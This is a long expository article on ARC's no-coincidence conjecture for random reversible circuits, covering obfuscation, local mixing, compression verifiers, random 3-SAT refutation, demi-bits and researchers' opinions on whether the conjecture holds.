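Even if $f$ is one-way, $V$ may still succeed. One-wayness limits algorithms that have to find a violating input, but $V$ receives advice and doesn't need to find one. For example, a verifier can follow a single wire and check that its bit always flips, without searching for inputs. Hiding P cryptographically in a circuit usually depends on a secret key, and the advice $\pi$ could contain that key. Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every verifier that accepts all circuits with P also accepts too many random circuits, no matter how helpful the advice is.

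## Can deliberately hidden structure give a counterexample?

Scrambling a circuit to hide its structure, which cryptographers have studied for decades, cannot by itself refute the conjecture. Suppose someone builds a circuit to have property P, then scrambles its gates until nobody can tell it from a random circuit. $V$ must accept the scrambled circuit, but it doesn't have to accept random circuits too, because the advice string can record every step of the scrambling.

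### Building a circuit that has P

Let $Z$ be the set of strings that end in $n$ zeros. A circuit with P can be built from three parts:

1. a circuit $A$ in which every gate sends strings in $Z$ to strings in $Z$;
2. a NOT gate on the last wire;
3. a circuit $B$ of the same kind as $A$.

An input in $Z$ is still in $Z$ after $A$. The NOT gate then changes its last bit to 1, which takes it out of $Z$. Since $B$ permutes $Z$, it cannot map a string outside $Z$ into $Z$. The output therefore never ends in $n$ zeros.

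A gate is allowed in $A$ and $B$ if, whenever all the wires it touches among the last $n$ hold 0, they still hold 0 afterwards. The number of allowed gates depends on how many of those wires it touches:

| Wires touched among the last $n$ | Allowed gates out of 40,320 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40,320 |
| 1 | $4! \times 4! = 576$ |
| 2 | $2! \times 6! = 1{,}440$ |
| 3 | $7! = 5{,}040$ |

If $A$ and $B$ behave like random permutations that preserve $Z$, the whole circuit computes a random permutation with P, and each run has at most about a $2^{-n}$ chance of exposing P. But the list of gates reveals the design, because nearly all the gates that touch exactly one of the last $n$ wires are of the allowed kind, compared with only one in 70 in a random circuit. The scrambling has to remove this pattern without changing the permutation.

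### Program obfuscation

Program obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs on chosen inputs. A 2001 result shows that this is impossible for programs in general. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) notes that obfuscating an arbitrary pseudorandom permutation cannot guarantee any meaningful security.

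Cryptographers settled on a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave the first construction based on fairly well understood assumptions, but its overhead is far too large for practical use.

This guarantee does not help hide P. A circuit with P never computes the same permutation as a circuit without it, so the definition allows their obfuscated versions to look completely different. Shmueli and Zhandry come closer with a special family of pseudorandom permutations. Anyone with a key can make a modified key that also applies a chosen extra permutation to the outputs, and the modified key hides this change. They prove that these permutations can be obfuscated securely if strong forms of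 indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. But their guarantee compares one obfuscated program with another, whereas disproving ARC's conjecture this way requires circuits that resemble a random list of gates.

### Local mixing

Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2024) propose a method that comes closer to this in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*. It repeatedly picks a few gates of a reversible circuit and replaces them with other gates that have the same combined effect. One replacement is easy to undo, but they hope that many will destroy all trace of the original design. They compare the process to a gas reaching thermal equilibrium.

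The simplest version, which only replaces neighbouring gates, does not work. Most pairs of gates act on different wires, so their order does not matter. Small replacements therefore mostly reorder the circuit, and an attacker can cancel the reordering by sorting the gates into a standard order. Canetti and colleagues instead pick gates that interact, even if they are not adjacent. An "inflationary" stage first replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger ones, which adds redundant gates. A "kneading" stage then replaces larger groups with others of equal size, to spread the redundancy so widely that nobody can find and remove it.

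This process only has to disguise random circuits of a fixed length. Three further steps extend it to any reversible circuit:

1. **Make a disguised identity.** Obfuscate the same random circuit twice and put one copy before the reverse of the other. Together they change nothing.
2. **Disguise a single gate.** Generate identities until one begins with the desired gate, then delete that gate. The remaining gates have the same effect as the deleted one, because each gate in this scheme undoes itself.
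3. **Join the pieces.** Put the disguised gates of the program in sequence and obfuscate again around each join.

The security proof for these steps assumes that the process for random circuits works and that long random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. It also needs a new "split-circuit" assumption, which concerns any circuit that is cut in two, with a random circuit and then its reverse inserted at the cut. The first half then ends with the random circuit, and the second begins with its reverse. The assumption is that if each half is replaced with a much longer random circuit that computes the same permutation as that half, the result looks like a random circuit of the same total length that computes the original permutation.

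Canetti and colleagues warn that this assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to generate the circuits it describes. They support the process for random circuits with informal arguments and call their analysis "far from rigorous".

An attack on ARC's conjecture would also require adapting the scheme to ARC's gates and layers. Each gate in the scheme always leaves the same two of its three bits unchanged, and only 46 of the 40,320 three-bit bijections do that, so $V$ could accept the scrambled circuits just by checking their gates. The attacker would then have to assume that a scrambled circuit with P looks like a uniformly random circuit, rather than like a random circuit for the same permutation.

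### An attack on an implementation

In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered a prize for breaking an implementation of local mixing. They generated a random program of 1,024 reversible operations on 64 bits and obfuscated it into more than 200,000 operations. Entrants had to find an equivalent program of at most 1,024 operations. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (Killari, 2025) describes how a standard compiler technique was enough to do this.

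The attack began with a table of every program with up to three operations on up to four variables. It searched the obfuscated program for short stretches that used at most four variables and replaced each with the shortest equivalent in the table. This alone removed over half the operations. Reordering independent operations exposed more stretches to simplify, as did merging variables where a truth table showed that merging them made no difference. Killari reduced the program to 1,023 operations and later to fewer than 800.

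The organisers then acknowledged a bug in their obfuscator that had made the challenge easier. Killari reports that the designers of local mixing had considered this type of attack and expect a correct implementation to resist it. The break is therefore weak evidence against the method itself, which remains unproven.

### The scrambling steps as advice

If local mixing, or some other method, makes circuits with P indistinguishable from random ones, then $V$ needs advice. A verifier that ignored its advice would have to accept every scrambled circuit and reject 99% of random ones. That would make it an efficient test for telling them apart, which indistinguishability rules out.

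It would not prove more than that, because cryptographic indistinguishability only concerns observers who lack the advice. For a scrambled version $C$ of the circuit built from $A$, the NOT gate and $B$, the advice can contain the original circuit and every random choice made during the scrambling. $V$ then does the following:

1. It checks that the original has the three-part design, by trying all eight inputs to each gate.
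2. It repeats the scrambling with the listed choices.
3. It accepts if the result is exactly $C$, gate for gate.

The scrambling takes polynomial time, so the list of choices has polynomial length and $V$ can repeat the process efficiently. $V$ never accepts a circuit that lacks P, because the original has P and the scrambling preserves the permutation. Better scrambling makes the advice harder to find, but $V$ can check it just as easily.

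A list of scrambling steps is a short proof that two circuits are equivalent. Local mixing therefore cannot connect every pair of equivalent circuits in a polynomial number of steps unless NP equals coNP, as Canetti and colleagues point out. Jordan found the same limit for rewriting rules. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) calls the result fragmentation: the circuits for a given permutation fall into separate sectors, and small replacements cannot lead from one sector to another in a reasonable number of steps. In the paper's simplest example, replacing two neighbouring gates at a time cannot turn one three-gate circuit into another that is equivalent to it.

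Because of fragmentation, a circuit with P might compute the same permutation as a plainly structured circuit but have no short path to it. The verifier that repeats the scrambling would miss such a circuit. But an attacker cannot produce one by scrambling the structured circuit for polynomially many steps, since those steps would be a short path.

### Any fixed procedure has the same weakness

The argument works for any polynomial-time procedure $G$ that turns a random seed into a circuit and outputs only circuits with P. $V$ can take the seed as advice, run $G$, and accept if the output is $C$. Every circuit that $G$ can produce then has valid advice, and $V$ never accepts a circuit without P. $V$ can handle any finite list of such procedures by trying each in turn.

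The guarantee that $G$ never fails is important. Suppose $G$ outputs a circuit without P for only one seed in a trillion. If the seeds are much longer than the circuits, those seeds could still produce more than 1% of all circuits, and $V$ would have to reject these circuits in some other way.

### Advice that exists but cannot be found

Recovering a seed from $C$ means inverting $G$. If $G$ is a one-way function, this is infeasible for anyone who did not generate the circuit. The conjecture can still be true, because it requires only that the advice exists.

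This matters because ARC ultimately wants to feed explanations of neural networks into algorithms, and an algorithm can only use an explanation it has. If a circuit's only valid advice is a secret seed, the conjecture guarantees that an explanation exists, but nobody except the circuit's maker can use it.

A seed may also explain very little about why a circuit has P. The record of a scrambling gives a reason, because it includes the original design. But if $V$ has the procedure $G$ built in, the seed shows only that $G$ produced the circuit. The reason $G$'s circuits have P may lie in a long mathematical proof that $V$ never reads.

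### Accepting every compressible circuit

A verifier built around particular procedures misses circuits produced by any other. Letting the advice supply the program that generates the circuit can cover many procedures at once. $V$ cannot check whether this program outputs only circuits with P, but it does not need to if it limits the program's length.

Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to specify a circuit of ARC's shape, so that there are $2^L$ circuits for a given $n$. Fix an exponent $k$. The compression verifier takes a program as its advice and accepts $C$ if the program

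- is at least 8 bits shorter than $L$, and
- prints $C$, given $n$, within $|C|^k$ steps.

There are fewer than $2^{L-7}$ programs of at most $L-8$ bits, and each prints at most one circuit. The share of random circuits with valid advice is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{L-7}}{2^L} = \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.78\%.$$

This verifier meets the average-case requirement without unproved assumptions. Saving 7 bits would not be enough, because the same count would give a bound of only 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

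The known structures that produce P save far more than 8 bits. At $n = 16$, if one of the last $n$ wires always flips, a program can number only the gates that allow this. This shortens the full 92,700-bit description by about 1,314 bits, minus the length of the program's own instructions. The unscrambled design with $A$ and $B$ saves about 16,000 bits in the same way. For very small $n$, the instructions may take more bits than the structure saves, but $V$ can use brute force in those cases.

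The compression verifier also accepts the circuits with untouched wires that force $V$ to make mistakes. Untouched wires leave fewer possible gates, so these circuits have short programs whether or not they have P. The 1 in 128 already includes these false acceptances.

### A shorter circuit is not a shorter description

The program must print $C$ exactly. Finding a smaller circuit that computes the same permutation is not enough, since most random circuits have smaller equivalents. Chamon and colleagues give a simple argument for this in the case of random Toffoli gates on $N$ wires. A gate can typically move past about $N$ others before one blocks it, and each of those has about a $1/N^3$ chance of being its inverse. A gate next to its inverse cancels with it, so roughly one gate in $N^2$ can be removed this way. This also makes it less surprising that the winning attack on the obfuscation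 prize ended with a program shorter than the original.

Canetti and colleagues show how the two kinds of compression are related. The smallest circuit for a permutation, together with the original circuit's position in a list of all equivalent circuits of the original's length, determines the original circuit. For most random circuits, this description is about as long as the original one, because the position takes about as many bits as the smaller circuit saves.

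### When the seed is longer than the circuit

If a procedure's seeds are much shorter than the circuits it generates, the procedure and a seed together form a short program that outputs the circuit, so the compression verifier accepts for all large $n$. Local mixing may use more random bits than the final circuit's description contains, so its seeds do not necessarily give a compression directly.

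Typical outputs are still compressible if $V$ may have a fixed table of random numbers for each $n$. Suppose again that $G$ outputs only circuits with P. At most about a $2^{-n}$ fraction of all circuits have P, so there are at most about $2^{L-n}$ such circuits. Most of the time, then, $G$ outputs a circuit whose probability under $G$ is not much below $2^{n-L}$. If we choose slightly more than $2^{L-n}$ seeds, spread evenly enough over all possible seeds, at least one probably produces that circuit.

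A simple formula with random coefficients, such as $s = az + b$ in a finite field, can generate these seeds from the numbers $z = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. The seeds it produces are pairwise independent, which is enough to make a hit likely. If the table contains about $L$ sets of coefficients, then each circuit that is not unusually rare among $G$'s outputs has at least one set that works. A program that specifies the set and the value of $z$ needs about $L - n$ bits, plus a term proportional to $\log n$ and the fixed length of $G$'s code. This total is well below $L - 8$ once $n$ is large enough.

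Scrambled circuits therefore tend to be compressible even when their seeds are long. The exceptions are circuits that $G$ produces much more rarely than its typical outputs. The verifier that takes $G$'s seeds as advice covers those.

### What a counterexample would need

If, for some $k$, the compression verifier accepts every circuit with P, the conjecture is true. A refutation must therefore show that for every $k$ there are infinitely many $n$ for which some circuit $C$ has P but no program of at most $L-8$ bits prints it within $|C|^k$ steps.

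With unlimited time, such a program always exists once $n$ is large enough. It can go through all circuits in order, keep those with P, and print the one at a given position. At most about a fraction $2^{-n}$ of circuits have P, so the position takes only about $L - n$ bits to state. At $n = 100$ this saves around 100 bits out of about 28 million, minus the length of the search instructions. But the program might have to test as many as $2^{28{,}000{,}000}$ circuits on $2^{200}$ inputs each. If P is as rare as $2^{-n^2}$, the saving is about $n^2$ bits, but the search is still infeasible.

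The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The time-bounded version, written $K^t$, counts only programs that finish within $t$ steps. In this notation, the compression verifier accepts $C$ when

$$K^t(C) \le L - 8, \qquad t = |C|^k.$$

Circuits with P have Kolmogorov complexity of at most about $L - n$. A counterexample requires that, for every polynomial time limit, some circuit with P has time-bounded complexity above $L - 8$. The circuit may differ from one limit to another. P would be a regularity in each of these circuits that no fast program could use to shorten the circuit's description.

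Anyone given a short, fast program for a string can easily check that it works, but finding such a program can be hard. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist exactly when $K^t$, for suitable polynomial $t$, is hard to compute on a noticeable share of random strings. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can reliably compute how far random strings compress. The theorem does not specifically cover circuits with P. Canetti and colleagues see their split-circuit assumption as similar in spirit to this kind of hardness.

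Nobody knows whether any circuit with P has such high time-bounded complexity. The random-permutation estimate suggests that none does for $n \ge 16$, because it makes P too unlikely to occur by chance. But the estimate is wrong for structured circuits, and it has not been proved right for all circuits that fast programs cannot compress.

If the compression verifier worked, the conjecture would be true for a disappointing reason, because the verifier's advice would show that $C$ is unusual but not that this has anything to do with P. ARC expected unsatisfying reasons of this kind, such as an easy search for violating inputs, to be more likely to make its conjecture true than false.

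### Could an explicit family be a counterexample?

A commenter on ARC's post argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. Because the conjecture allows any polynomial bound on $V$'s running time and on the length of $\pi$, a counterexample must be an infinite family of circuits. Someone would have to prove that every circuit in the family has P, but that proof has a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as the advice $\pi$ for each circuit.

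The argument works for a family that a single fast algorithm generates. If the algorithm prints the circuit $C_n$ when given $n$, its code is a program of constant length for every circuit in the family. For large $n$, the compression verifier accepts all of these circuits without using the proof that they have P, provided its time limit is long enough to run the algorithm.

Neyman replied that this covers only constructive proofs. Someone might show that for every $V$ there is a circuit with P that $V$ fails to accept, without identifying the circuit.

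Even an explicit description may not help $V$ if computing the circuits from it takes too long. For any verifier $V$, let $C_n$ be the first circuit of ARC's shape, in alphabetical order, that has P but no advice that $V$ accepts. If such circuits exist for infinitely many $n$, they form a family whose members can each be found by brute force. The definition immediately proves that every member has P. To use this proof as advice for a given circuit, however, $V$ must also confirm that the circuit belongs to the family, and the only obvious way to do so takes exponential time.

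A refuter could even use families that fast algorithms generate, as long as no single family has to defeat every verifier. Each verifier has a fixed polynomial limit on its running time. Against one that runs for at most $|C|^3$ steps, the refuter could offer circuits that take $|C|^4$ steps to generate. A verifier with a higher limit could regenerate these circuits from their seeds, but the refuter could then offer a family that takes even longer to generate. The refuter would still have to prove that each verifier accepts no other advice for the circuits offered against it.

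## How does it compare with older conjectures about random instances?

The Alignment Research Center describes its weakening of NP = coNP as new "to our knowledge". It acknowledges that the conjecture resembles many earlier conjectures in complexity theory, including some about random circuits. The two closest lines of research are the search for short proofs that random formulas are unsatisfiable and the search for generators whose outputs seem random even to an attacker who receives advice.

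### Random formulas without short proofs

A random 3-SAT formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, each of which joins three random variables, or their negations, with "or". A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability $7/8$, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is $2^n(7/8)^m$. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, this is about $10^{-47}$, so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable. Random formulas shift from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.267 clauses per variable, according to *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2013).

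Unsatisfiability is a coNP property, like the circuit property P. The expected number of satisfying assignments shows that nearly all dense formulas are unsatisfiable, but it does not prove that any particular formula is. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that at any fixed density above the threshold, resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute almost every random formula. Haken's earlier bound covered only the pigeonhole formulas. Random formulas are hard for resolution because any small group of clauses mentions so many different variables that one assignment can satisfy the whole group. A proof must therefore combine a large part of the formula to reach a contradiction.

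In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than these methods. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, state his hypothesis for strong refutation, which means certifying that every assignment fails at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clauses. Under this hypothesis, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large constant density, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for most random formulas. Feige derived hardness-of-approximation results from such assumptions, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how later researchers used similar ones to show that some learning problems are hard.

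Known polynomial-time algorithms for strong refutation need about $n^{1.5}$ clauses. With fewer, the main algorithms cannot distinguish a real satisfying assignment from patterns that are only locally consistent. For example, the assignments 100, 010, 001 and 111 all satisfy the clause "$x$ or $y$ or $z$", yet if we pick one at random, any two of its bits look like independent coin tosses. For fewer than $n^{1.5}$ clauses, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) lists only algorithms that take time $\exp(n^\delta)$ for some $\delta < 1$. The quantum version of Feige's hypothesis looks similar to the original, but Chan and Xu found that it is false, because two overlapping quantum constraints can conflict in a way that classical clauses cannot.

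In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, but outside specialists had not yet validated it. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give the claimed running time at bounded density as $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This grows faster than any polynomial, so the claim would not refute Feige's hypothesis even if it is correct.

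### Witnesses for denser formulas

A refuter that receives advice can refute sparser random formulas than the known polynomial-time algorithms can. In 2006 Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that random formulas with about $n^{1.4}$ clauses almost always have short witnesses of unsatisfiability. For 10,000 variables, ignoring constants, that is about 400,000 clauses, compared with a million for the known algorithms.

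They assume that some assignment satisfies every clause and derive a contradiction. A literal is a variable or its negation as it appears in a clause.

1. In a random formula, each variable appears about as often negated as not. Roughly half of all literals are therefore true, which is an average of 1.5 per clause.
2. A bound on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the formula shows that the three literals agree in about a quarter of the clauses. They cannot all be false in a satisfied clause, so about a quarter of the clauses have three true literals.
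3. The remaining three quarters must then average one true literal each. Since each has at least one, almost none has two. Nearly every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals.
4. The witness lists small groups of clauses in which this is impossible. The simplest group is "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" with "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". Together they always have an odd number of true literals, so they cannot both have an odd number.

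Larger groups work the same way if they have an even number of clauses and an odd number of negations, and every variable appears an even number of times. Each group contains at least one exception to step 3. If the witness lists enough groups with little overlap, there are more exceptions than steps 1 and 2 allow.

A rough count explains the exponent 1.4. Random fluctuations in the first two steps allow about $\sqrt{nm}$ exceptions. The number of separate groups can exceed this only if each group has at most about $k = \sqrt{m/n}$ clauses. Suitable groups of $k$ clauses start to appear when $m$ reaches about $n^{1.5}/\sqrt{k}$. Substituting for $k$ gives $m^{5/4} = n^{7/4}$, so $m = n^{1.4}$.

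A verifier can check all of this quickly, but finding the groups may be hard. The local search that Wu and colleagues tested finds witnesses only at densities above about $8n^{0.59}$, or about 18 million clauses for 10,000 variables. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) formalises the reasoning behind the witnesses to obtain short proofs in propositional logic.

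The witnesses don't cover formulas with constant density. Ryan O'Donnell conjectured that even nondeterministic algorithms, which may use advice, cannot refute random 3-SAT at that density. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, propose a version of this conjecture for denser formulas with longer clauses. They assume that for every power $n^c$, there is a clause length $k$ such that no Arthur–Merlin protocol refutes random $k$-SAT formulas with $n^c$ clauses at an error of 1%. In such a protocol, the verifier tosses coins publicly and then receives advice that may depend on the tosses. Li and colleagues write that disproving their assumption would be a breakthrough in SAT algorithms.

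### The opposite pattern of errors

A refuter must never accept a satisfiable formula, but it may fail to accept some random unsatisfiable ones. ARC's $V$ must instead accept every circuit with property P, though it may also accept a few random circuits that lack P. Most dense random formulas are unsatisfiable, so a refuter has to prove that typical formulas are unsatisfiable. Most random circuits lack P, so $V$ has to reject typical circuits.

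An analogue of ARC's conjecture for formulas would require a verifier that accepts every unsatisfiable formula and rejects 99% of random ones. Such a verifier can exist only at densities where random formulas are usually satisfiable. At 1.5 clauses per variable, the analogue is trivially true. If a variable is always negated or never negated, we can give it the value that satisfies all its clauses and then delete those clauses. At this density, repeating the step satisfies almost every random formula. The verifier can reject when this procedure succeeds and accept otherwise, and it needs no advice.

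Unsatisfiability at this density is also much more likely to occur by chance than P. Eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negations, make a formula unsatisfiable. A random formula contains such a set with probability $n^{-13}$, up to a constant factor.

### Demi-bits and super-bits

Steven Rudich introduced a related idea in 1997, while studying why lower bounds on circuit size are hard to prove. A generator is an efficiently computable function $g$ that stretches an $n$-bit seed into a longer string. Ordinary pseudorandom generators are secure if no efficient attacker can tell their outputs from random strings. An attacker with advice can always tell them apart, because the advice can be the seed, and the attacker can run $g$ on it and check whether the result matches the string.

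Rudich's definitions rule out this attack by making the attacker certify that a string is random, instead of certifying that it came from the generator. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, state them for nondeterministic circuits $D$ of size $s$. Let $y$ be a random string and $x$ a random seed. To break super-bits, $D$ needs

$$\Pr[D \text{ accepts } y] - \Pr[D \text{ accepts } g(x)] \ge \frac{1}{s}.$$

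To break demi-bits, $D$ needs

$$\Pr[D \text{ accepts } y] \ge \frac{1}{s} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[D \text{ accepts } g(x)] = 0.$$

In both cases, a secure generator must resist every $D$ of size below $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Any $D$ that breaks a generator in the demi-bits sense also breaks it in the super-bits sense, so every super-bits generator is a demi-bits generator. It is open whether the existence of demi-bits implies the existence of super-bits, and nobody has proved that either exists. Rudich proposed a super-bits generator based on the subset sum problem, and Tzameret and Zhang knew of no other candidate.

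Super-bits, like ordinary pseudorandom bits, can be stretched from one extra bit to polynomially many. The standard proof turns an attack on the long output into an attack on a single step by finding a small gap between two probabilities. A small gap is not enough for demi-bits, because the attacker's error on the generator's outputs must be exactly zero. Tzameret and Zhang found another method that turns one extra bit into $n^c$ extra bits for any constant $c < 1$. This stretch is sublinear. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) assumes linear or polynomial stretch because its results require it.

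Li and colleagues use demi-bits to go from hardness for many strings to hardness for every string. Suppose that for at least half of all strings $y$, a proof system has no short proof that $y$ is not an output of $g$. Call these strings hard. Pajor's lemma, a combinatorial result, implies that for at least half of all sets of output positions, every pattern of bits on those positions extends to a hard string. Keeping only the output bits of $g$ at one such set of positions gives a shorter generator that is hard for every pattern. This is because a short proof that the shorter generator misses some pattern would also prove that $g$ misses the hard string extending it, and no such short proof exists. The proof system only has to meet the mild condition that extra clauses never make a refutation much longer. De Bona's attempt to strengthen the average-case part of ARC's conjecture had to assume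 Reduction-Regularity instead.

### The conjecture in terms of coNP sets

ARC's conjecture has a similar form to demi-bits if we consider the circuits for which $V$ accepts no advice. The circuits for which $V$ accepts some advice form an NP set, so the rest form a coNP set. The conjecture is true exactly when some coNP set contains 99% of random circuits and no circuit with P.

The no-coincidence conjecture is false exactly when every coNP set that contains 99% of the circuits for all large $n$ also contains a circuit with P for infinitely many $n$. The circuits that the compression verifier rejects form a coNP set of this size.

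A demi-bits generator has the corresponding property for NP sets, with nondeterministic circuits in place of a single algorithm. Every NP set that contains a noticeable share of all strings also contains at least one of the generator's outputs. This restates the definition, since breaking the generator means giving an NP set of that size that contains none of its outputs.

No efficient generator can do the same for coNP sets. A seed proves that a string is an output, so the generator's outputs form an NP set and the strings it never produces form a coNP set. If the output is at least seven bits longer than the seed, the generator produces at most $1/128$ of all strings of that length, so the coNP set contains over 99.2% of them. Rudich's definitions exclude the attack of guessing the seed, but ARC's $V$ may use this attack, just as $V$ can take the seed of a scrambled circuit as advice.

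The table compares the errors that each task allows. "Rejecting" means accepting no advice.

| Task | What acceptance should indicate | Forbidden errors | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refute random 3-SAT | The formula is unsatisfiable | Accepting any satisfiable formula | Rejecting some random unsatisfiable formulas |
| Break demi-bits | The string is not an output | Accepting any output | Rejecting most other strings |
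| Break super-bits | The string is probably not an output | None in particular | Both kinds, if random strings pass noticeably more often than outputs |
| Satisfy ARC's conjecture | The circuit may have P | Rejecting any circuit with P | Accepting 1% of random circuits without P |
| Satisfy the exact version | The circuit has P | Both kinds | None |

Neither refutation nor demi-bits has ARC's combination of errors, which supports its claim that the weakening is new.

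### Do these hypotheses settle the conjecture?

The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, or if an efficient algorithm can find violating inputs. The hypotheses about random formulas and demi-bits are not known to imply either the conjecture or its negation.

Any hypothesis that implies that the no-coincidence conjecture is false must also imply that NP and coNP differ. Feige's original hypothesis is not known to imply this, because it limits only algorithms without advice. For the same reason, the existence of one-way functions is not known to refute the conjecture.

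O'Donnell's conjecture and the existence of demi-bits each imply that NP and coNP differ. If the classes were equal, short proofs would refute every unsatisfiable formula and certify every string outside a generator's range. Under these hypotheses, some large coNP sets, such as the unsatisfiable formulas, have no large NP subsets. But ARC's conjecture fails only if the circuits that lack P, a large NP set, have no coNP subset containing 99% of all circuits. No known argument converts one kind of statement into the other.

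The existence of demi-bits is also compatible with one way the conjecture could be true. Tzameret and Zhang show that demi-bits exist exactly when nondeterministic attackers that never err, but may give no answer, cannot decide for enough random strings whether the string has a short, fast program. The hard part is certifying that a string has no such program. The compression verifier only has to check that one exists, and the program itself is the certificate. The verifier could therefore accept every circuit with P even if demi-bits exist.

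If a generator runs for longer than its attackers, an attacker that guesses the seed has no time to check the guess. Tzameret and Zhang point out that in this setting, the ordinary definition of pseudorandomness makes sense even against nondeterministic attackers. Large coNP sets, as well as large NP sets, would contain outputs of such a generator, as long as an attacker could test membership within the time limit. But a generator that imitates random circuits will mostly produce circuits without P. Refuting ARC's conjecture this way would require, for each $V$, a generator that runs for longer than $V$ and produces only circuits with P that $V$ still cannot distinguish from random ones.

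## Who thinks it true or false, and could it be unprovable?

ARC's researchers believe the conjecture, while outside researchers who have given an opinion mostly doubt it. Neither side has anything close to a proof. They disagree about how much to trust a probability estimate that no theorem supports.

### ARC's reasons for believing it

Neyman and Hilton rely mainly on the intuition that Gowers described. A circuit without special structure should have P with probability about $e^{-2^n}$, so a circuit with P probably has some structure that explains it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this is an unusual reason to believe a conjecture in complexity theory, where confidence more often comes from years of failed attempts to find an algorithm.

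ARC also has some experimental evidence. A commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from all $n$-layer circuits with P should have a short explanation. ARC replied that it had tried this with small circuits, and that the reason they had P was obvious from looking at them. It gave no circuit sizes, sample sizes or data, and acknowledged that larger circuits might be different.

The smallest case is consistent with ARC's reply. At $n = 1$, a gate with P sends the four strings ending in 0 to the four ending in 1. It must then send the four ending in 1 to the four ending in 0, so it always flips the third bit.

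Chance should matter more in slightly larger circuits with $n^2$ layers. At $n = 3$, these circuits have 9 wires and 27 gates, and a random permutation of that size has P with probability about 1 in 10,000. Circuits in which one of the last three wires always flips are much rarer, about two in $10^{14}$. If nine layers are enough to mix the bits well, most circuits with P at this size probably have it by chance.

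However, the commenter asked about circuits with $n$ layers, which leave more room for simple structure. With $n = 4$ and four layers, about one circuit in 750,000 always flips one of the last four wires, whereas only about one random permutation in 26 million has P. If ARC sampled shallow circuits like these, it should have found obvious structure.

With $n^2$ layers, circuits with a flipping wire already outnumber the lucky ones at $n = 8$, but they make up only about one circuit in $10^{98}$. They are too rare to find by drawing circuits at random and keeping those with P. A more basic limitation is that sampling finds typical circuits with P, while the conjecture requires advice for every such circuit. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence for the conjecture.

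### The sceptics

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. When a commenter asked how he knew, he said he had done his PhD in Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors. He did not describe their reasons. De Bona also leans towards thinking it is false, though he offers no direct argument against it.

Westover, who posted the notes *refuting NCP* as awestover, expects the no-coincidence principle to hold, for "dumb reasons", in many "squishy", roughly compressible systems, but not in general. The compression verifier would be one such reason if every circuit with P were compressible. Westover's first attempted counterexamples used distributions, including random formulas, in which the strange property really was rare. ARC's principle applies when a property looks almost impossible by a heuristic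 estimate but structure makes it more common than the estimate predicts. After Hilton objected to their assumptions, Westover marked these attempts as ones that "don't count".

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk published on his blog in December 2025, Aaronson credits the question to Paul Christiano, formerly of ARC, and describes himself as sceptical. He suspects that when something as unlikely as P does happen, it may by default happen "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Deliberate obfuscation would not be enough to make the conjecture false, because the advice could record how someone scrambled the circuit. Aaronson's suspicion would have to hold for circuits whose history is also too long or too slow for $V$ to replay.

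Aaronson states the question for neural networks with $2n$ input bits and $n$ real outputs. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from one in which every input produces at least one positive output. He compares an input with only negative outputs to one that makes an AI "kill all humans". With $2n$ input bits, the expected number of such inputs is $2^n$, as for P, so having none would be a coincidence, unlike in the earlier paper by Dunbar and Aaronson. The inputs should still be strings of 1s and −1s, as in that paper, because a tanh network without offsets maps the all-zeros input to an all-zeros output.

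Dunbar and Aaronson think the answer would have implications for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. If the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, they would take this as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would conclude that inscrutable circuits can probably be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models. The second inference is too strong, because the conjecture is false even if each verifier misses only one circuit with P at infinitely many sizes, and these circuits could be extraordinarily rare.

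### Objections from very long proofs

One commenter on ARC's post called the general no-coincidence principle "almost certainly false" and saw no reason to think ARC's formal version more likely to be true. He argued that some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

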